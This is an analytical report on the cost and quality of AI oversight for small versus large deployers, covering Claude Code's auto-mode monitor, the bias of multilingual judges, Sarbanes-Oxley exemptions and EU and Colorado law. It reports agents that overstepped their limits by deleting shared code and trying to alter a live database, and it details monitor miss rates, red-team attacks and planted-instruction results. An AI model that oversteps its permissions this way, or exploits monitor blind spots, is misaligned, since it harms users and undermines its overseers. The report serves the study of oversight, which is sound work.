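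### The same judge in another language

Two deployers can use the same model, at the same price, and still get different oversight because their customers write in different languages. When eight open-weight evaluators scored matching questions and answers in 23 languages, their scores differed significantly between languages and were more generous in those with less available training text. Frontier evaluators showed the same bias, so a bigger budget doesn't remove it.

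An ordinary accuracy test can miss this problem. Suppose a judge gives a good English reply 8 and a bad one 4, but gives the equivalent replies in another language 9 and 7. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its accuracy on pairs is 100% in each language. But if the shop accepts every reply that scores at least 6, the bad English reply is rejected and the bad one in the other language is accepted.

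The evaluators in these tests were right on more than 90% of pairs, but their acceptance rates under a single threshold differed by up to 43% between languages. A safety filter with a single threshold is therefore more likely to pass harmful text in a language with less training text. The evaluators tended to give higher scores when they were less certain, but uncertainty didn't explain the whole difference.

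A deployer could set a separate threshold for each language, but would need labelled examples in each. If 500 labels are enough for one language, a shop that serves customers in four needs 2,000, and it may struggle to find people who can label them. The shop would also have to identify the language of each message, which is unreliable when a message mixes several. Validation therefore costs more with each added language, so a small firm in a multilingual country pays more for the same quality of oversight than one of the same size whose customers all write in English.

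### A monitor that comes with the agent

A provider can spread the cost of validation over all its customers by building a monitor into its agent. Anthropic has done this with auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer.

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command or edit. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests and eventually stopped paying close attention. They could switch the requests off, but then nothing checked the agent. In incidents at Anthropic, one agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, and another tried to alter a live database.

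Auto mode replaces most of the user's approvals with an AI monitor:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo.
2. Everything else goes to a *classifier*, a model that decides whether to allow or block the action. It first answers with a single token, under instructions to block if in doubt.
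3. If the first answer is to block, the model looks at the same record again and reasons before it decides.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

A separate check scans the web pages, files and other material that the agent reads for planted instructions.

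The classifier originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not their results or the agent's explanations. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier became worse at spotting actions that went too far. Without the user's messages, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested. Caldwell and colleagues recommended giving monitors of security-testing agents much the same information.

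### The March and August figures

Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show what each stage contributes.

| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary calls | Misses on 52 real actions that overstepped | Misses on 1,000 simulated data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a request to "clean up" a code change as permission to overwrite shared history.

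With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. If a company that watches its own staff use the agent every day could gather no more than that, a three-person firm has little chance of building a similar test.

The false alarms also create less work than they would in the shop, because in auto mode the agent usually handles the block on its own. A small team can therefore use the monitor without hiring anyone to review its alarms.

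Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the classifier with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, which gave them coding work in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which the system would never run.

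The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change.

The human testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Careful review may still help, since the testers had no code or customers of their own to lose. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

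The study also doesn't show that auto mode improved from 83% in March to 89% in August, because the August commands were clearly dangerous, while the March actions included cases that depended on what a user had meant. The study counted only dangerous commands, so it measured recall but not false alarms.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This result is closer to real use, but users chose their own mode, so people who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. Another AI model also graded the harm.

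For many programmers, the realistic alternative to auto mode is no check. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with approval requests switched off. A monitor that misses one dangerous action in six is still a large improvement over having no check.

### Who got it first

Individuals and small teams got the classifier for free before large companies. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging customers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra tokens the classifier uses. A week later, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless a customer had already chosen another setting.

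Customers on the Enterprise plan, and those using Claude Code through the API or a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, still had to switch auto mode on. Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month and drop the classifier charge for them too, but first wanted to give administrators time to review the change. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week for customers on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations.

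This order is the reverse of what we would expect from the hospital figures. A freelance programmer received a monitor that Anthropic had tested on thousands of cases, without asking for it or paying extra. A large bank first had to decide whether to use it, although its administrators could also turn auto mode on for everyone at once.

Large customers can still get more out of the same monitor. By default, it treats only the user's current code project as trusted. A company with specialists can configure it to recognize the company's servers and storage accounts, add its own rules and apply the same settings to all staff. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for its 550 employees. A small firm that never changes the settings gets Anthropic's cautious standard rules, which may be good enough for ordinary coding.

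The bigger limit is that auto mode protects only users of Anthropic's own products. The online shop's refund agent is a separate system built on a rented model, so the shop has to choose, pay for and test its own monitor. If the shop hires a freelancer to work on its website with Claude Code, the freelancer's commands may get better checking than the agent's refunds.

### What dependence on the provider costs

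The disadvantage of bundled oversight is a loss of independence, which is half of DeAngelo's definition of audit quality. Anthropic builds the agent, writes the monitor's standard rules, and published all of the results above. It has a reason to avoid disasters, but it also profits when agents work longer without interruption, and a monitor that blocked twice as much would be harder to sell. It advertises that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25% more code changes.

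Outside firms carried out some of the tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with simulated cases, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The results on attacks that Apollo kept secret are better evidence, because Anthropic could not have prepared for them. On those attacks, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of what the old one had caught.

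A second outside test is less informative about the monitor. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try planted instructions on several agents, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models running auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode, so the agents resisted almost all the attacks by themselves. The difference was much larger for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which has a similar built-in monitor. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and about 6% with the monitor on. OpenAI had released a newer version of its monitor before Anthropic published the results.

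Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier keeps them from influencing its judgment, but it can't help if both models wrongly believe that a command is harmless. It also makes a second opinion fairly easy to get, because another provider's model could judge the same user messages and tool calls without access to the agent's private reasoning. At the earlier list prices, sending 5,000 calls of 8,000 tokens each to GPT-6.2 Astra would cost 360 dollars. The free default monitor gives small customers better oversight, but few are likely to pay for an independent check when they already have it.

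Deployers could instead share the cost of oversight. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose this for hospitals, many of which use the same language models, in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*. If each hospital recorded its use in a standard form, several could pool their findings about a model's weaknesses without exchanging patient data. AI judges would screen outputs often and cheaply, and people would review the cases they flagged. They stress that the judges need to be validated for each job, which a group of hospitals can afford more easily than one. But they offer no results from a working network, and an independent hospital would still need someone to keep the records.

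## Should small deployers be held to the same standard?

The main argument for holding all deployers to one standard is that a patient who gets the wrong treatment suffers as much at an independent hospital as at one in a large system. Patients and customers also rarely know what monitor a deployer uses, so they can't avoid deployers with weak monitors. And an exemption for small firms favours the deployers least able to pay for the harm they cause.

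Supporters of proportionate duties point first to fixed costs. Suppose the law required every deployer to run the $50,000 test from the earlier example each year, and a small clinic had an AI tool that saved it $30,000 a year by sorting patients' messages. The clinic would give up the tool, while a large hospital chain would keep the same one. The rule would protect the clinic's patients from the tool's mistakes, but they would wait longer for replies, and over time some might move to the chain.

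### When a fixed cost is worth paying

A simple sum shows where the two sides disagree. A duty with a fixed cost prevents more harm than it costs if

number of checks × harm prevented per check > fixed cost of the duty

If a $50,000 test prevents five cents of harm per check, it is worth requiring only from deployers that run more than a million checks. If it prevents five dollars of harm per check, as it might where mistakes can injure people, the threshold drops to 10,000 checks. Some deployers are exempt under this calculation even though it counts every victim's loss in full.

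However, this calculation doesn't include the number of employees. A five-person firm can run an agent that makes millions of decisions, so a headcount threshold would exempt some of the deployers that most need testing. Supporters of one standard can also reject the calculation because it gives a small firm's customers less protection for a reason that has nothing to do with them.

Both sides gain if the fixed cost of testing falls. If 100 similar shops shared one test, each would pay $500, and at five cents of harm per check, the test would be worth its cost at 10,000 checks instead of a million. Much of the practical question is therefore who could pay for shared testing.

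### A rule that exempts small companies

The closest thing to an experiment on this question comes from American company law. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 covers *internal controls*, the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch errors and fraud in its accounts, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess each year whether these controls work, and Section 404(b) requires an independent auditor to check that assessment.

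Internal controls do for a company's accounts roughly what a monitor does for an AI agent. Section 404(a) is like requiring deployers to test their own monitors, and section 404(b) is like requiring an outsider to confirm the test.

All listed companies must follow section 404(a), but many are exempt from 404(b). In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, and in 2012 it exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) extended the exemption to companies with up to $700 million of publicly held shares if their annual revenue is below $100 million. Many of these are biotechnology firms that spend years developing a product before they can sell it.

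*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated the exemption's savings and costs. It estimated the savings by comparing how much audit fees rose at exempt and non-exempt companies from 2003 to 2014, according to Free Writings' *Section 404(b) Auditor Attestation Real Costs* (2018). Exempt companies saved an estimated total of $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014.

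The costs came from companies that failed to report that their controls were ineffective. Ge and colleagues estimate that leaving the problems unfixed lowered these companies' operating performance by $719 million, and that not disclosing them delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

These two costs shouldn't be added. The $935 million is a delayed fall in market value, so investors who sold before it gained roughly what the buyers lost. Part of the fall may also reflect the same poor performance that the $719 million measures. Lost performance alone comes to about $1.85 for every dollar saved in fees. But the savings leave out the time that company staff would have spent answering the auditor's questions and finding documents. If that time was worth $331 million over the eight years, the total savings equaled the lost performance.

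Shareholders of every exempt company shared the savings, but only those of the misreporting companies bore the costs. Auditing only the misreporters would have been much cheaper, but nobody could have identified them without doing the audits.

### Studies that disagree

Other research at least partly supports the exemption. Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd-Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, found that small companies pay proportionately more for internal control audits, even after a new auditing standard meant to scale these audits to company size. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the costs exceed the benefits.

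Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) used the $75 million threshold to compare companies that had to comply with similar ones that could still wait. Compliance led companies to report earnings more cautiously, but on balance it lowered small companies' market value. That result covers the law's early years, when compliance was most expensive, and combines the effects of the managers' assessment and the auditor's check.

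*Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* examines whether the cheaper half of the law, management's assessment of its own controls, is enough for companies worth less than $150 million. When the smallest of these companies had to start assessing their own controls, their likelihood of a material misstatement fell more than it did for slightly larger companies, which were already subject to an auditor's check. This suggests that self-assessment helps. It is weaker evidence that an auditor adds nothing, since the larger companies may have improved years before.

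GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that in a sample of 96 companies, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption, and then levelled off. For a company at the $75 million threshold, that increase is about 0.3% of the value of its publicly held shares.

GAO also read 100 announcements by companies that had to correct their published accounts. Of the 56 exempt companies, 73% reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the 44 non-exempt companies. With so few companies, a gap that size could easily be chance. The sample also includes only companies that made corrections, so it can't show whether exempt companies make them more often. GAO's 2013 study found that they did, although small companies might make more errors with or without an auditor's check.

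The studies largely agree that the check costs small companies proportionately more. They disagree about whether it is worth the cost, partly because, as the accounting firm Schneider Downs notes in a summary of the debate, audit fees are easier to measure than frauds and errors that never happened. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty, since it would have to weigh the known cost of testing a monitor against a guess at the losses it prevents.

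### Moving the line

In May 2026, the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from the auditor's check. Only those with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares would still need it (Ho, *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*). The Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* cites an SEC estimate that about 60% of the companies now subject to the check would become exempt. Filepoint (2026) gives 20 July 2026 as the deadline for comments.

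Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* reports two more SEC estimates that explain the appeal of such a high threshold. The 80.8% of companies below it account for only 6.5% of the total value of publicly held shares, so an investor who cares about the market as a whole would lose the auditor's check on very little of it.

That reasoning is much weaker for AI. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so a smaller company's false accounts can do them less harm, but a small deployer's agent can cause losses many times larger than the deployer is worth. Someone who owns shares in many small companies also receives part of the savings in audit fees along with part of the losses, while a deployer that skips testing keeps the savings and leaves much of the risk to its customers.

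Exemptions can also make a rule look more successful than it is. Audit Analytics' *Major Improvements Seen in ICFR Due to Filer Status Change* found that in 2020, the share of mid-sized companies whose managers reported ineffective controls fell from 12.8% to 9.1%. Part of the drop came from a new SEC definition that moved some companies out of the group. If an AI regulator exempted small deployers and then published the average miss rate of the rest, that rate could also fall without any monitor improving.

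### How European rules treat size

The EU's AI Act gives small companies some relief, but mostly as providers. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 extended much of this relief to "small mid-caps". The Council of the European Union describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendment, which has three main kinds of relief:

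- Small and medium-sized providers and small mid-caps can use a simplified form for the technical documentation of a high-risk system.
- A provider's quality management system can be proportionate to its size, and some small providers can follow parts of the requirement in a simpler way.
- For most offences, the maximum fine for a small mid-cap is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, as it already was for smaller companies. For larger companies it is the higher of the two.

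Providers must still respect "the degree of rigour and the level of protection required", whatever their size. In principle this combines both positions, because it allows less paperwork while requiring the same protection. The amendment includes little on how a small provider is supposed to pay for that protection.

The amendment leaves Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, unchanged. Once those duties apply in December 2027, a ten-person recruitment agency that uses a high-risk system to screen job applicants will therefore have the same oversight and monitoring duties as a bank that uses it. *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), from the trade group ACT, argues that the high-risk rules were disproportionate for small companies and welcomes the changes. Most of the changes help ACT's members that build AI systems more than those that only use them.

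The agency does benefit from the lower fines. For most breaches of a deployer's duties, the limits are €15 million and 3% of turnover. The agency's maximum fine is the lower of these, or €60,000 on a turnover of €2 million, while a large company's is the higher, so at least €15 million. The lower limit prevents a single mistake from closing the agency, but it also weakens the incentive to comply. If meeting a duty cost €50,000 a year and one offender in ten received the maximum fine, ignoring the duty would cost the agency an average of €6,000.

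Concern for small firms also led the EU to weaken one duty for everyone. The AI Act used to require all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Now they only have to "take measures to support" it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the burden, particularly on smaller enterprises, as one reason for the change, but it applies equally to the largest banks.

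### What became of Colorado's exemption

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad AI law in the United States, with an explicit exemption for small deployers. *Colorado 6-1-1701 Part 17 Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) covered systems that influence important decisions such as hiring and lending. It required deployers to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and publish a summary of how they managed the risks.

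Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip all three duties if they used the system as its developer intended, didn't train it on their own data and gave consumers the developer's impact assessment. They still had to tell people about the system, offer an appeal and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

The exemption therefore let a small firm rely on the provider's work, but only while it used the system in the way the provider had assessed. A recruitment agency using an unmodified screening tool would have qualified, but training the tool on the agency's own past hires would have ended the exemption, because the provider's assessment would no longer describe the system in use.

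The law never took effect. Colorado postponed it from February to June 2026, and in April the AI company xAI sued to block it. In May the state replaced it with a narrower law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's challenge could still delay the new law.

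The new law has no exemption for small deployers. But as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out, it drops the requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments for everyone. Those requirements had separated large deployers from small ones. The law also drops the specific duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, which had applied even to the smallest deployers, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

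The remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure. A deployer must tell people when it uses such a system, and explain the system's role within 30 days of a decision that goes against them. It must also offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase that may let small firms offer less. The law doesn't address AI monitors or how well they work. It probably wouldn't apply to the online shop's refund agent at all, since refunds aren't among the decisions it covers.

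Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, based on an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. With so little enforcement, whether anyone checks its compliance may matter more to the agency than whether it is formally exempt.

### Laws and promises that cover only giants

The other American rules that mention size do not cover small deployers at all. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same revenue threshold. A high threshold makes more sense in these laws than in a law about deployers, because they concern dangers from models that only very well-funded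 companies can train.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, covers even fewer companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

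The accord brings outside auditors to the companies that could most easily have paid for them, much as the SEC's proposal would keep the auditor's check only for the largest companies. Small deployers might benefit if the auditors examine the models and monitors that these companies rent out. But an auditor at OpenAI can't tell whether the shop shows its monitor the customer's request or whether anyone there reads the alarms.

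### Who would pay for something better?

Lawmakers have more options than applying one rule to everyone or exempting small firms. The table compares six remedies.

| Remedy | Who pays | What it fails to fix |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum tested recall for high-risk uses | Each deployer | The fixed cost of testing, and alarms that nobody reads |
| Disclosure of the evaluator and how the deployer validated it | Each deployer, though not much | Harm to people who can't choose the deployer or never read the notice |
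| Free public tools and shared labels | Donors, governments and firms that contribute | The lack of staff to use them, and tasks the labels don't fit |
| Monitors supplied by the provider | The provider, then its customers through prices | The provider's conflict of interest, and shared blind spots |
| Required insurance | Deployers, through premiums | Poor care that the insurer can't see |
| Centrally paid auditors | Taxpayers, or all deployers through a levy | A shortage of auditors, and findings that lead to no penalty |

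A minimum recall comes closest to treating every victim equally, but a small firm needs as many test cases as a large one to show reliably that it complies. Suppose the law requires a recall of at least 90%. A regulator could plant 200 harmful cases and pass any monitor that missed no more than 12. A monitor with a true recall of 90% would pass about 3% of the time, and one with a recall of 95% would pass about 80% of the time. If the regulator instead used 20 cases and allowed two misses, a monitor with a recall of 80% would pass about 20% of the time.

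The law would also have to limit false alarms and define when a deployer must test again, such as after changing the prompt or model.

The provider could do much of this testing once for all deployers by publishing the recall of a standard setup. A deployer could rely on that result if it kept to the setup, but would have to run its own test if it changed the prompt or hid the user's request. This applies the idea behind Colorado's abandoned exemption to monitors. This approach would work best for common jobs such as customer service, where thousands of deployers could use nearly the same setup.

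Disclosure costs less, and US financial regulators have already tried it. In 2013, GAO recommended that the SEC consider requiring companies to disclose whether they had the auditor's check. The SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) then added a box for this to the front page of the annual report. It also exempted more companies from the check, but investors could at least see which companies had gone without it.

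An AI deployer could similarly state which evaluator it uses, how many cases the evaluator was tested on, what share it missed and who ran the test. Colorado's new law already lets someone who asks about a decision against them learn the name, version and developer of the system used, but not what checked that system.

Investors can rely on analysts to read such disclosures and can sell their shares if they dislike the results. A job applicant can't easily choose an employer by its monitor's miss rate, and a stranger harmed by a leak has no choice. Disclosure would probably help business customers, insurers and courts more than the public. It could also discourage testing, because a deployer that never tests has no bad result to publish. Requiring such a deployer to disclose that its evaluator is untested would partly solve this.

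Free tools reduce what small deployers have to spend. ROOST, a non-profit that technology companies helped to launch in 2025, develops open-source safety tools, and anyone can download safety models such as gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard. But the models were already cheaper than the labelling, so sharing labels could save small firms more. If 50 shops each labelled 10 transcripts, which would take each shop about half an hour at three minutes per transcript, they would have 500 labelled transcripts to share.

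Shared labels suit some tasks better than others. Nearly every shop would agree that its agent shouldn't send one customer's address to another customer. But a refund that one shop owes under its policy may be a mistake at another, so each shop would still have to label its own refunds. The shops would also have to remove customers' details before sharing anything. If the labels were public, developers could train evaluators on them, and a high score on those labels would no longer show that an evaluator works on new cases.

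Monitors supplied by the provider, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, require the least effort from a small firm but leave the provider checking its own product. Outside auditors like those in the White House Accord could help if they tested the monitors and published the results, but as reported so far, the accord requires neither.

As described earlier, insurers can't easily tell a good monitor from a bad one, which is a weakness of requiring insurance. A standard recall test would give them a figure to base premiums on, so requiring both insurance and a minimum recall would work better than requiring either alone.

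Centrally paid auditors could give small deployers independent checks without making each one pay the full price. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI for high-risk decisions, and a regulator audits 50 of them a year at $10,000 each. If a levy based on how many of these decisions each firm makes covers the $500,000, a firm that makes 0.1% of the decisions pays $500. Deployers also wouldn't choose their own auditors, a change that helped make pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

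But one audit every 20 years might not change a small firm's behaviour. If failing cost it $60,000, the expected penalty would be $3,000 a year, far less than the $18,000 it would save with the weaker monitor in the earlier example. The regulator would do better to test every firm often, which is more practical for AI agents than for factories because a program can send planted requests to 1,000 agents in an afternoon. Each deployer would have to give the regulator a way to cancel any resulting refunds and job offers. The requests would also have to arrive unannounced among ordinary ones, or a firm could rent the best monitor for the day of the test.
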